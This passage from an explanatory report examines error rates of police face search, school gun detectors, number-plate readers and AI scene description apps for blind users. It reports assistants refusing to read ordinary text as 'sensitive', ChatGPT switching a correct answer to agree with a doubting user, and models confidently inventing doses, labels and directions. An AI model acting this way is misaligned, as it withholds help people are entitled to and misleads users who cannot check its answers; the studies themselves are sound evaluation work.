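Police forces generally describe a face search as a source of leads, not proof. On this view, a false candidate takes up some of an officer's time but does no harm to an innocent person, because the investigation will rule them out. This reasoning is sound if investigators look for evidence that could clear the candidate. Jacksonville Beach's written policy called results "strictly investigative leads", yet on Dillon's account, the officer mostly collected evidence that agreed with the match. A policy that treats a match as only a lead also needs to say what counts as checking it. The laboratory's tests did not measure how well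 people spot a wrong candidate, which has been studied in separate experiments.

Police can also point to 962 arrests in London, and many of those people might otherwise have stayed at large. The evidence for retrospective searches is thinner. POST's figures for live scans include correct results, but its 2024 figure of 252,798 retrospective searches counts only the searches themselves. Even a count of arrests would not settle how often the software was right, because an arrest is not a conviction.

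The third part of the case is that software has improved, which is largely true. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released the version behind the bias findings in 2020 and has updated it several times since. In response to the findings, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Idemia's results support the purchase, at the right threshold and on good pictures. But better software helps in practice only when a force installs it and sets the threshold properly, and British police were still using a 2020 product in 2025.

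If the suspect is not in the gallery and no threshold applies, a more accurate search of a larger gallery returns a more convincing lookalike, who is more likely to fool a detective and a witness. No algorithm would have corrected Fargo's belief about which pictures West Fargo had searched.

None of this gives a rate of wrongful arrests. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 known cases in the United States, and according to the ACLU complaint, a photo line-up led a witness to pick the wrong person in more than half of them. Defenders of the technology can fairly point out that 15 is a small number for a large country with many searches, but it is also a minimum, because it includes only the cases that became public. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. To make it possible to calculate a rate, police would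 have to record every search, whether it led to an arrest, and what happened to each suspect.

The known cases probably differ from the unknown ones, too. Dillon lived at the other end of Florida from the crime, and Lipps lived several states away from Fargo. Others on the ACLU's list come from Georgia, Oklahoma and North Carolina, while the crimes took place in Louisiana, Maryland and Florida. Living far from the crime makes a mistake easier to demonstrate. Someone who resembles the suspect and lives three streets away has a much weaker alibi, and may find it far harder to show that the software picked the wrong person.

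## Weighing alerts for weapons and number plates

Police usually run a face search because they already have someone to identify. A gun detector checks images from a school's cameras all day, with no suspect and usually no crime to investigate. Guns hardly ever appear in those images, and that rarity largely determines how far an alert can be trusted. Number-plate readers also check every passing vehicle, but they look for matches with a list, and an officer can catch many of their mistakes by looking at the plate.

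### How a camera flags a gun

Gun detection software generally runs on a building's existing security cameras. A network trained on pictures of firearms scores anything in the video that resembles a gun. At Omnilert, a Virginia company that says its product is in more than 600 schools, monitoring staff review any alert whose score reaches a threshold before the school receives it (Matthews, 2026). ZeroEyes, a competitor, has military and police veterans check each image before it alerts anyone (ZeroEyes, 2026).

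The software depends on several assumptions:

- **The gun is visible and large enough in the image.** At 20 pixels per foot, a handgun seven inches long covers about 12 pixels from end to end.
- **Something shaped like a gun is a gun.** A camera cannot tell a good replica from a real weapon. ZeroEyes' system once put a school into lockdown over a clarinet, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.
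- **Someone who holds an object like a gun is holding a gun.** In an older announcement, Omnilert described its software as also recognising "physical behavior consistent with gun violence". Pupils hold phones and snacks in all sorts of ways.

### Why one alert in 106 is real

Suppose that one image in ten million shows a gun, and that the software catches 95% of those images and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest. In a billion images, 100 show a gun. The software flags 95 of those and about 10,000 harmless images. By the base-rate formula from the first section, about one alert in 106 is real.

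The table shows the effect of cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth, and of adding a human reviewer who rejects 96% of the false alerts but also 5% of the real ones.

| Per billion images | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Gun images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% (1 in 106) | 5 |
| False alarm rate ten times lower | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% (1 in 12) | 5 |
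| Original software, with a person screening | 90 | 400 | 18% (1 in 5) | 10 |
| Both | 90 | 40 | 69% (2 in 3) | 10 |

In this example, having a person screen the alerts helps more than the better software does, but it doubles the number of missed gun images. The person also needs time to look, and must reject about a hundred pictures for every one that shows a gun, so it is easy to reject a real one out of habit.

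The figures are for single images, but a school needs to know how well the software handles a whole incident. A gun that stays in view for ten seconds gives the software several chances to detect it, but if the gun is too small or half hidden in one image, it probably still is in the next.

All these numbers are invented. The first row would be unworkable for a large school district, because 7,000 cameras each supplying one image a second would lead to about 6,000 false alerts a day. The real rate seems to be far lower in Baltimore County, Maryland, which has roughly that many cameras. A lawyer suing the county puts it at 12 false positives a day, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Across 165 schools, that averages about one per school every two weeks.

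### What is known about accuracy

The best public figures come from Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated Baltimore County's use of Omnilert. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. So out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required notifying the police.

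The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* takes this to mean that 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that some of those alerts showed replicas or other objects worth a closer look, so the software wasn't necessarily wrong 99% of the time. This makes little difference to the people who receive the alerts, because more than 99 in 100 still did not require police. The figures also exclude any guns the software missed.

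Independent tests are scarce, and gun detection seems to have no public counterpart to NIST's comparisons of face recognition. *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* describes a trial by one customer, the school district EUSD, which had officers carry weapons in front of its cameras. One car park camera produced no detections, although an officer drew his weapon and held it up well within the advertised range. This result comes from a single camera and a 2022 version of the software, but any buyer could repeat the test on its own site.

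Otherwise, the claims come from vendors. ZeroEyes advertises "high accuracy and reliability" and thousands of verified detections, and another ZeroEyes brochure mentions over 1,000 real-world dispatches. Counts of successes can't be turned into an error rate without the numbers of missed guns and false alarms. Omnilert (2026) says that it trains on carefully selected real-world pictures instead of relying mainly on synthetic ones. This may well help, but a description of the training doesn't show how well the system performs.

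### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a lift home from football practice. He had a packet of Doritos. The times below come mostly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Details marked "allegedly" come from reports by IBTimes UK (*AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*) and WMAR-2 News on the lawsuit the four filed in November 2026. No court has ruled on these allegations.

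| Time (pm) | What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 | The software flags an object in Allen's hand, allegedly with 90% confidence | A threshold above 90%, at the price of more missed guns |
| 7:04 | Omnilert's monitoring team approves the alert, which goes to school staff and police | A closer look at the video |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it | A cancellation that also disabled the original alert |
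| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, allegedly with a screenshot | A call to the school safety office |
| By 7:21 | The officer calls the local precinct because it is after school hours, and it allegedly sends cars | A check on whether the alert was still active |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | A look at the picture, which the officers allegedly had |

At least six police cars came. According to the lawsuit, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no weapon.

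Omnilert said the image closely resembled a gun. An officer showed it to Allen, who thought it looked like a bag of crisps, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County councilman calls for review of school gun-detection system*. The inspector general found that the packet alone had not set off the alert. The inspector general's report, as quoted by The Banner, describes an item that stuck out slightly beyond Allen's fingers and was held at an angle near his hip or pocket. Allen had said he put the empty packet in his pocket when he finished eating, so the camera may have caught him doing that. If so, the software probably relied on the position of his hand as much as on the object.

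The 90% figure is as hard to interpret as the "93% match" in the Dillon case. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools needed police, so either nearly all had much lower scores or the number was not a calibrated probability. Omnilert could settle this by publishing how often alerts at each score turned out to be real.

In the human check, three people reached the right answer in about two minutes. But the cancellation arrived as a separate text message, and the original alert kept its link to the video. The principal opened the link, paused the video and enlarged it. The inspector general found that a user zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation, and the principal told investigators that she noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer says that she overrode it. On either account, someone meant to receive alerts only for information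 could restart one that the responsible staff had closed.

The doubt also disappeared before police arrived. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary from UA.News, reports that the principal's message said the object "might not" be a weapon. The first officer to arrive was responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Sending it to so many people gave the cancelled alert more ways to reach a patrol car. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages and training staff twice a year. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it. A drill would test the procedure better than a training log, because the district could send a harmless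 alert, cancel it and see whether anyone still acts on it.

CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Omnilert said afterwards that the system "operated as designed", and that the schools superintendent agreed. That is fair if the system consists of the software and the first reviewers. But a school relies on the whole process of handling an alert, and that process also failed by being slow, which should worry its supporters most. Thirteen minutes passed between the alert and the principal's report. If the gun had been real and the safety office had wrongly cancelled the alert, that delay would have largely wasted the early warning.

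The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it analyses moving objects and does not consider race. Relatives of Allen, who is Black, dispute the finding. Leaving race out of the input doesn't guarantee equal error rates, as the face recognition tests showed. The published findings don't count false alerts by race, so they can't establish whether these fall more often on Black pupils.

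### Does a missed gun cost more than a false alarm?

Omnilert replied to the lawsuit that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". Lumana, another vendor, asks buyers in its guide *AI Gun Detection Accuracy* whether they would rather investigate ten false alarms or miss one real threat. Most people would choose the false alarms if the question were put that way.

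The argument can be written as a condition. Sending armed police is worthwhile if

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *a*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *m* the harm that the response would prevent and *a* the harm it does when the alert is false. With one real alert in 106, *m* must be more than 105 times *a*. Someone could reasonably accept that, since a school shooting can kill many children and most armed stops end without a shot. After the human screening in the table, *m* needs to be only about four and a half times *a*.

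Lumana's question therefore understates the number of false alarms, and it also treats every false alarm as an investigation. If the investigation takes two minutes in an office, *a* is tiny and the argument is strong. If it involves officers pointing guns at a boy, *a* includes the chance that he panics or runs and someone shoots him. The vendors' argument supports sending doubtful pictures to a reviewer, but not acting on an alert that the reviewer has rejected.

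The value of *m* covers only the harm that the alert would prevent. In January 2025, a 17-year-old killed a fellow student and himself in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and Omnilert's system there raised no alarm before the shooting. Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun was not visible to the cameras. A school spokesman said that the gunman wasn't close enough for an accurate reading, according to a lawsuit described in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. If the gun was out of sight, the system would have missed it even at a threshold that allowed more false alarms.

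Even a correct alert may add little if witnesses are already calling the police. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, told Ars Technica that he had never seen one where notification was lacking, and that the money spent on gun detection could have paid for a counsellor, Futurism reports. His point is weaker when a camera system spots a gunman in the car park before any person does, which is the case vendors emphasise. Weighing missed guns only against false alarms also leaves out other uses of the money, such as the $2.6 million that Baltimore County's contract costs over three years.

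### Reading number plates

A number-plate reader finds the plate in an image, straightens it and turns the characters into text. The software then looks for that text in a list of wanted vehicles, often called a hotlist. It can use the local plate format to correct errors. For example, a current British plate has two letters, two digits and three letters, so a round character in the third position must be a zero, not the letter O. A foreign or personalised plate may not follow this format, and the same correction can then make a correct reading wrong. The format also can't be used to correct an error when the software confuses one digit with another.

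In 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread Denise Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which was listed as stolen. The photograph was too dark and blurred to read. The stolen vehicle was a grey GMC truck, and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. Officers stopped her at gunpoint and handcuffed her on her knees before they checked the whole plate. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described the stop in its 2014 ruling in Green v. City and County of San Francisco, and left it to a jury to decide whether the stop was lawful. The technology was much older than today's, but an officer behind the car could have compared the seven characters, the make and the colour by eye.

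If a number-plate reader gets each character right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, it misreads about 0.7% of seven-character plates. Suppose it reads a million plates, 100 of them on a list of wanted cars, and one misreading in 300 produces a listed plate. It then raises about 99 correct matches and 23 false ones, so 81% of its alerts are correct matches. That is far better than the gun detector's one in 106, mainly because wanted cars are much more common in this example than guns are in the other.

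A correct reading can still lead to a wrongful stop if the list is out of date. When police recover a stolen car, someone has to remove it from the list, and every copy has to update. Until then, each accurate reading can send officers after the owner. Recovered cars probably cause more than their share of alerts, since their owners drive them past cameras every day, while a thief may hide a stolen car or change its plates. A better camera cannot fix this, so a buyer should ask how old the entries are and how quickly deletions reach patrol cars.

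Vendors' accuracy figures for plate readers need the same caution as those for gun detectors. IPVM, an outlet that tests security equipment, reproduces a critic's complaint that Flock, a major US supplier of plate readers, would not let IPVM obtain one to test, although IPVM had tested all of Flock's main competitors. Flock still called its technology "best-in-class". A police force can measure much of this itself by checking a random sample of readings against the photographs, and by recording how many alerts officers reject before a stop and how many turn out to be wrong afterwards.

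## Judging scene descriptions given to blind users

A blind person who asks a phone for the dose on a medicine box can't check the answer by looking, as a police officer can with a plate reader's alert, so an error may go unnoticed until it does harm. The software has improved greatly since 2023, and many blind people use it every day. Its remaining errors are often harder to notice than the old ones, because they are fluent, specific and plausible.

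### From reading aloud to answering questions

Early phone services relied on sighted people. VizWiz, introduced in 2010, sent a blind user's photograph and spoken question to sighted people online, who often took a while to answer. Be My Eyes later connected users with volunteers by live video, and Aira did the same with trained, paid agents.

Apps such as Microsoft's Seeing AI took over narrower tasks. The user picks a mode, such as reading a page, scanning a barcode or describing a scene, and the app reads out the text or a short caption. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera. Both identified every word in print such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

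In September 2023, Be My Eyes released Be My AI, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, call it the first publicly available system of this type designed for people with visual impairments. A user can photograph almost anything, hear a description and then ask questions about it. Seeing AI has since added a similar feature. Smart glasses from Envision and Meta offer this kind of assistant hands-free, using a camera in the frame. The camera points wherever the user's head does, so results from hand-held phones may not apply to glasses.

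Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, report a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that included 290 blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions. Of these users, 51% used the descriptions at least once a day, and 93% used them to read text.

The new models' errors also tend to be harder to spot. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the autumn of 2023, when most were still using the older reading software. One was used to hearing web addresses end in "dot corn", because the software had read the *m* as *rn*. Another heard "Heetos" and knew it meant Cheetos. These errors are easy to spot because nobody would write them. A vision-language model is trained to produce likely text, so its mistakes tend to be words that could plausibly appear on the packet.

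### How a blurred label becomes a clear answer

A vision-language model fits each fragment of its answer to both the picture and the words so far, so when the picture contains little information, the answer depends mostly on the words. The odds of one answer over another work much as they do in an occupancy map, except that the starting odds come from the words. These odds are then multiplied by how much better the picture fits the first answer than the second.

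Suppose a tablet is sold in strengths of 100 mg and 200 mg, and the training text mentions the 100 mg strength 7 times for every 3 mentions of the 200 mg. A user photographs a box that says 200 mg. If the photograph is sharp, it might fit "200" a thousand times better than "100". The odds of 200 are then 3/7 × 1,000, or about 429 to 1, and the model is almost certain to give the right answer. If the photograph is blurred, it might fit "200" only 1.5 times better. The odds are then 3/7 × 1.5, or about 0.64 to 1, and the model favours the wrong answer, 100 mg, with a probability of 61%. These numbers are invented, and no model does this calculation explicitly. In both cases, though, the user hears a short, clear sentence that doesn't include the probability.

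Bad framing has a similar effect. If the photograph cuts off the line with the dose, the visible name of the medicine still suggests a typical dose. The requested detail may also be on another side of the packet. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two seasoning bottles. A participant asked for the ingredients while showing the camera a side that didn't list them. ChatGPT gave the usual ingredients of such seasonings. When she asked it to check the label, it repeated much the same list and then asked whether she could read the label herself.

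The model produces "I can't read that", like any other sentence, only if training has made it likely enough. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes it less likely, because people prefer answers that sound helpful and dislike being told that the model is unsure. They did not test this explanation.

Systems that describe scenes to blind users regularly have to handle poor photographs, because it is hard to aim a camera without seeing the screen. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested four vision-language models on 1,859 photographs of products taken by blind and low-vision people. Of these, 1,130 were blurred, badly framed or rotated. All four models identified products less accurately when a photograph had one of these flaws, and even less accurately when it had several. The researchers assembled the collection for the test, so it doesn't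 show what share of everyday photographs are flawed.

### Two weeks with GPT-4o

The study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gives the best evidence of how often these answers are wrong in daily life. Twenty people, 13 blind and seven with low vision, each used the app VisionPal for two weeks between October and December 2024. The researchers built it to work like Seeing AI and ran it on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The user took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions.

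The participants made 551 entries, and the researchers compared the app's output with the photographs. They gave a description 3 points if it contained no invented detail, 2 if it contained one and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.91, and 92% of descriptions scored 3. An earlier diary study by the same group, with an older captioning model, averaged 1.96. The two scales may differ, though, because a 3 in the earlier study meant that the caption matched how a person would describe the scene, while a description in the new study could leave out something important and still score 3.

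Answers to questions were much less reliable. Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged that 549 could be answered from the photograph.

| Result | All 549 answerable questions | The 156 about text or graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or correct but incomplete | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| Declined | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
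| Ignored, or the software failed | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

(The paper's discussion gives 331 fully correct answers, but the results section's 311 is the number that matches its 56.6%.)

These percentages include questions that got no answer. Of the 118 answers that users did get about text or graphics, 54 (46%) contained something false. The errors were small and easy to miss, such as a wrong cooking time, a wrong address or 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Among answerable questions of all other kinds, 17% got a false answer.

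The 22.2% also leaves out the 77 questions most likely to produce a guess, those that could not be answered from the photographs. The share of false answers across all 626 questions is between 19% and 32%, depending on how many of those 77 got a false answer.

*Abstention*, declining to answer because the evidence is too weak, was rarer than the 10.8% figure suggests. Most of the refusals to read text happened because the model treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it still tended to give a confident-sounding answer. Its treatment of sensitive content was also inconsistent. One participant heard a complete letter about his salary, while another could not get the model to read an envelope.

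Participants nevertheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average and their satisfaction at 4.13. Only 26 of 446 completed entries got one of the two lowest trust ratings. These usually followed errors that the participant could discover by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. For example, one participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould on it and was told that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it. The ratings can't reflect errors that nobody noticed. The trust had some basis because the descriptions were nearly always accurate, but users who come to trust the app to describe rooms may then trust it to read labels. One participant gradually stopped checking its answers because they had so often been right.

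All the study's participants were experienced users, who may take better photographs and ask better questions than beginners. The researchers also told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which may have reduced risky use. GPT-4o is now an old model. Its successors probably read labels better, but that needs testing on blind people's own photographs, since a maker's scores on sharp pictures are a poor guide to performance on blurred ones.

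### Questions about things that are not there

In 2018, researchers released a test set from VizWiz, containing photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. Some of the photographs are blurred or badly framed, and some questions can't be answered from the picture. Systems lose marks if they answer those questions instead of saying that the picture doesn't contain the answer.

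Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, used VizWiz in a wider test of 12 freely available models. They chose the tasks after surveying 106 people with visual impairments, whose main complaint was inaccuracy. The two models that had been trained on VizWiz questions scored 75.6% and 72.2%, while the others scored between 40.2% and 65.1%. But when the researchers translated 500 of the questions into 34 other languages, these two models' scores fell to 16.9% and 30.7%. Training on VizWiz seems to have helped them mainly in English.

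The team also wrote 882 questions about 98 videos that blind people had filmed. Some were about an object's colour, shape or number, and some were about its position. Others were about things that were not in the video, so the right answer was that the video didn't show them. One of these was "What does this parcel say?", and a model's answer was "Amazon".

| Score (%) | Colour, shape or number | Position | Absent items |
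|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 78.2 | 63.4 | 7.7 |
| VideoChat-Flash | 72.4 | 64.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 71.9 | 58.5 | 12.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 17.7 |

The other three models scored between 9.0% and 13.4% on absent items. LLaVA-Video was the best at describing what was there but the worst at recognising that something was missing, so a high score for description doesn't show that a model will report when it can't see something. Telling the models to express uncertainty where necessary improved some slightly, but led others to express doubt about questions they could have answered.

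Another language model marked the answers, so the exact scores depend partly on how it marked them, though the gap between columns is too large for that to be the explanation. The models tested are open ones from about 2024, but the apps that most blind people use run on larger commercial models.

Hildebrandt (2026) describes this study for a wider audience in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, so her article should not count as separate evidence. In it, Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says that the hardest questions get the most confident answers. The scores for absent items support part of this, because the models answered when they should not have. But the test scored the content of the answers, not how confident they sounded.

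The models also had trouble with unusual objects. The seven that could process video scored between 52.2% and 69.8% at naming everyday things such as a remote control, but between 20.8% and 44.2% on equipment made for blind people, such as a Braille display. Such equipment is presumably rare in training pictures. Only one of eight models tested could read Braille from an image. Another model learned to do so after training on tens of thousands of examples, so the gap can be fixed. The software's owners had not included Braille, although blind people are an obvious group of users.

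### Talking to a live camera

With live video, the user can correct a bad picture during the conversation. Chang and colleagues tested this with eight people, six of them blind, using the video mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2024. The participants tried to identify objects and find their way around an unfamiliar building and its surroundings.

ChatGPT did well when the object was still and the answer was in view. It identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. It also got one participant to tilt a wrapper away from the light to remove the glare, an adjustment that a single photograph doesn't allow.

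ChatGPT did badly whenever the user needed it to keep watching, because it spoke only in reply to a question. It repeatedly told participants that it could describe things as the camera moved. But when one participant asked it to tell him when a bottle's main label came into view, he turned the bottle all the way round and heard nothing. A woman looking for an umbrella had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times.

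It also filled gaps with general knowledge. When asked about the calories in a carton of juice, it gave a typical range of 150 to 170, but the cartons in the test contained 100 or fewer.

A doubtful question can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which is troubling for anyone who wants to check an answer. One participant had two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, and ChatGPT identified the scent correctly. When she asked whether it was sure that the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer. When she asked what the label said, it answered that the scent was definitely peppermint citrus, and it later apologised for having said grapefruit. This tendency to agree with the user is known as *sycophancy*.

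The software can also keep to a wrong description when a user challenges it. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues had a photograph in which Be My AI mistook their white cane for a hiking pole. When the user asked whether it might be a white cane, the app still called it a hiking pole. Users can therefore learn very little about which description is right from whether the software changes its answer.

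### How users check an answer

Blind users can judge an app better by testing it than by arguing with it. Most of those Alharbi and colleagues interviewed had learned an app's weaknesses by trying it where mistakes were harmless or where they already knew the answer. In a bar one of them knew well, Be My AI listed brands the bar didn't sell.

Blind users can often check a description by **touch or sound** when the possible answers feel or sound different. Seeing AI or a similar app described one participant's packet as possibly an ice pop, but the participant could feel three corn cobs under the plastic. Another participant can roughly tell tinned beans from tinned tomatoes by shaking the tin.

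Blind people usually ask a sighted person when a mistake would matter. Some participants chose friends or family to help with important documents, but asked whoever was around about small things, such as the colour of a shirt.

**Acting on the answer** is sometimes a safe way to check it. One participant wanted to give family members the extension number of an office phone. Be My AI read out a number, and the participant dialled it to see whether the phone on the desk would ring. The call reached the school counsellor instead.

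**A second photograph or a second app** is easy to try, but two readings can fail together, as two car sensors can. Suppose that each reading of the dose on a medicine box is wrong 20% of the time and that only one wrong answer is plausible. If the errors are independent, both readings are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so readings that agree are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. If the readings always fail together, that figure is 80%, the same as for a single reading. Two apps may run on the same company's model, and two photographs from the same angle have the same glare. Turning the box or moving to different light makes the second photograph more useful.

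Two apps can also disagree and leave the user no way to choose between them. When one participant photographed a room, one app mentioned a clock and the other a hat. Another participant asked Be My AI about the buttons on a grill and could tell that it had the order wrong, but Seeing AI was no help because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

Nearly all these methods fail for medicine doses. A 100 mg tablet may feel the same as a 200 mg one, and so may their boxes. The user wants to avoid testing the dose by taking it. Context doesn't help because both doses are plausible, and pill bottles are hard to photograph because they are round. One person in the survey by Hanuschock and Silverman asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. That answer was too absurd to do harm, but if the tool had said "apply twice a day" instead of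 "once a day", the wording would not have alerted the user to the mistake.

A barcode is better evidence of a product's identity than a scene description, because its last digit is calculated from the others, so the app can detect any single misread digit. The barcode works only if the app's database lists the product, and it doesn't contain a pharmacist's instructions for a particular patient. The user needs another person to confirm the dose once, and can then mark the box with a Braille sticker or a rubber band.

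Apps could make checking easier. Participants in both studies wanted to hear how to improve a picture, for example by moving the phone left or turning the bottle. Seeing AI's guidance for documents named only the visible edge, so users had to work out which way to move and how far. Opinions on confidence scores were mixed. One person would have used a low score as a cue to find a human reader, but another doubted that software could measure its own accuracy without knowing what the page said. That objection goes a little too far, because a maker can check the scores against thousands of known labels. An unchecked score, though, would be worse than none.

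### Walking

A wrong description of a shirt can be corrected later, but a person who is walking may act on an answer within a second or two. The answer describes the scene as it was when the camera captured it. If the software takes three seconds to process the picture and finish speaking, a user walking at 1 m/s has covered 3 m by then. A spoken warning therefore has to be about something at least 3 m away, plus the distance the person needs to stop. A white cane reaches little more than a metre ahead, but it has almost no delay.

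The cane's main weakness is that it misses obstacles that don't reach the ground, such as a branch at head height. A camera could help most with these. But several vision models rely on a rule that links an object's distance to its height in the picture, and overhanging objects break that rule. A useful trial would therefore include branches and open lorry tailgates as well as bins and bollards.

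Trial evidence is thin. Of the studies above, only the one by Chang and colleagues had people walk with a vision-language model, and it had eight participants, with two researchers alongside who could step in. All eight raised problems with the directions, which were mostly wrong or unclear:

- ChatGPT directed one participant to a staircase behind her, where there was none.
- It placed a lift behind a wooden door, and on further questioning gave typical building layouts as the reason.
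- It told people to turn round when they had already done so, because it had no reliable record of where they had been.
- It kept up encouraging remarks such as "You're almost there!" while people were going the wrong way.

The last habit worried one participant, who pointed out that somebody might hear it just before stepping off an edge. OpenAI displayed a warning against using the feature for live navigation, but it vanished quickly and screen readers could not read it, so it did not help the people who most needed it.

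The successes came when participants combined the descriptions with their own skills. A woman with some sight in one eye couldn't see the glass doors she was looking for. ChatGPT directed her towards a bright area, and she found the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in. In corridors, participants used their canes to detect obstacles and asked about signs and lifts, which a cane can't find. This split is sensible, because a wrong answer about a lift leads only to a short detour.

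None of the tasks in the study involved crossing a road. One participant in the diary study tried the app on a crossing light, but only once, which is too little to judge its reliability. A car at 30 mph covers 40 m in three seconds, so a road that was empty in the picture may not be empty by the time the description ends. An app that wrongly reported "walk" only once in 100 crossings would still do so about seven times a year for someone who crosses twice a day. Many of those errors would cause no accident, because the user also listens for traffic, but electric cars can be hard to hear.

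A developer who wants to sell a walking aid needs trials that count missed obstacles and wrong directions, measure the delay of each warning, and compare people using the aid with the same people using only a cane or a guide dog. High scores for describing photographs cannot replace these trials. Karamolegkou and colleagues say that they left navigation out of their tests.

### What users gain

The people in these studies knew the apps could make errors, and most kept using them. Their reasons deserve as much attention as the error rates. In the diary study, a Paralympic athlete used VisionPal on a treadmill to check that her guide dog was still nearby. A man moving house used it to find the right box among many. A potter started 46 conversations, many of them to learn how his sculptures would look to a sighted person. The app let all three do this without having to find somebody willing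 to help at that moment.

Independence also includes privacy, and asking a neighbour to read a bank statement means showing it to them. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 60% of description users would rather use AI than a human reader for sensitive material if the tool neither kept nor shared the image. Only 17% of disabled users would if the images went to a technology company. A buyer should therefore ask where the images go, because for many users this decides whether the app is better than asking a person.

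A fair comparison is between the software and a blind user's other options, not between the software and perfect sight. Those options are a volunteer who may not be available, a paid service such as Aira at around $65 a month, or going without help. For reading a menu or sorting tins, an answer that is right four times out of five is a large improvement on no answer.

However, 61 of the 290 blind and low-vision users in the survey (21%) reported that an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users. One described how the AI misread a tax form, which would have led to serious filing mistakes if a person hadn't checked it. Half of these users rely on the software every day, so the rate of harmful errors per use could still be low. But people can report only the errors they discovered, and the sighted users had a much better chance of discovering theirs in time.

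The gains and the risks mostly attach to different tasks, which makes the choice easier than it looks from the overall percentages. Most of the everyday benefit comes from questions where a mistake does little harm or soon becomes obvious. The serious danger is in a smaller group, including doses, allergens and crossings, where a wrong answer sounds as convincing as a right one and the user finds out too late. Declining more often would also withhold some correct readings, so a maker has to show that its app can tell correct readings from wrong ones. A buyer can begin by asking blind testers to photograph medicine boxes, some with the dose out of view, and counting how often the app gives a dose that isn't in the photo.

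## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

When an app gives a dose that isn't in the photo, the system needs a way to flag that answer as doubtful. Developers try to do this with a *monitor*, software that runs alongside the recognition system and scores how far to trust each picture or answer. Monitors measure different things, so a buyer needs to know which problem a given monitor can detect.

### Three questions for a monitor

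A monitor may check whether the sensor is impaired, whether the input is unlike the training data, or whether the system's answer is likely to be wrong. These can come apart:

| Situation | Sensor impaired? | Unlike the training data? | Answer likely wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens, common in training, with a lorry close ahead | Yes | No | No |
| A horse-drawn carriage, absent from training, which the system labels "vehicle" | No | Yes | No |
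| A sofa on a dry, sunlit road, which the system labels "car" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sharp photo of a medicine box from the side without the dose, when the user asks for the dose | No | No | Yes |

The medicine box is the hardest case because the picture is sharp and ordinary, so neither a blur check nor a comparison with the training pictures would flag it.

A driving monitor can use the raw sensor data, the numbers inside the network, the final output or a mixture of these, according to Yatbaz and colleagues. Some monitors estimate whether accuracy has dropped, because the correct answers aren't available on the road. Others store how well the system has performed in similar conditions, or look for inconsistencies, such as an object that the tracker still follows but the detector has lost. In Tempe, a monitor that looked for inconsistencies could have treated the pedestrian's changing label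 as a warning. But this method works only if enough of the system's other decisions are right, and two parts that make the same mistake look consistent.

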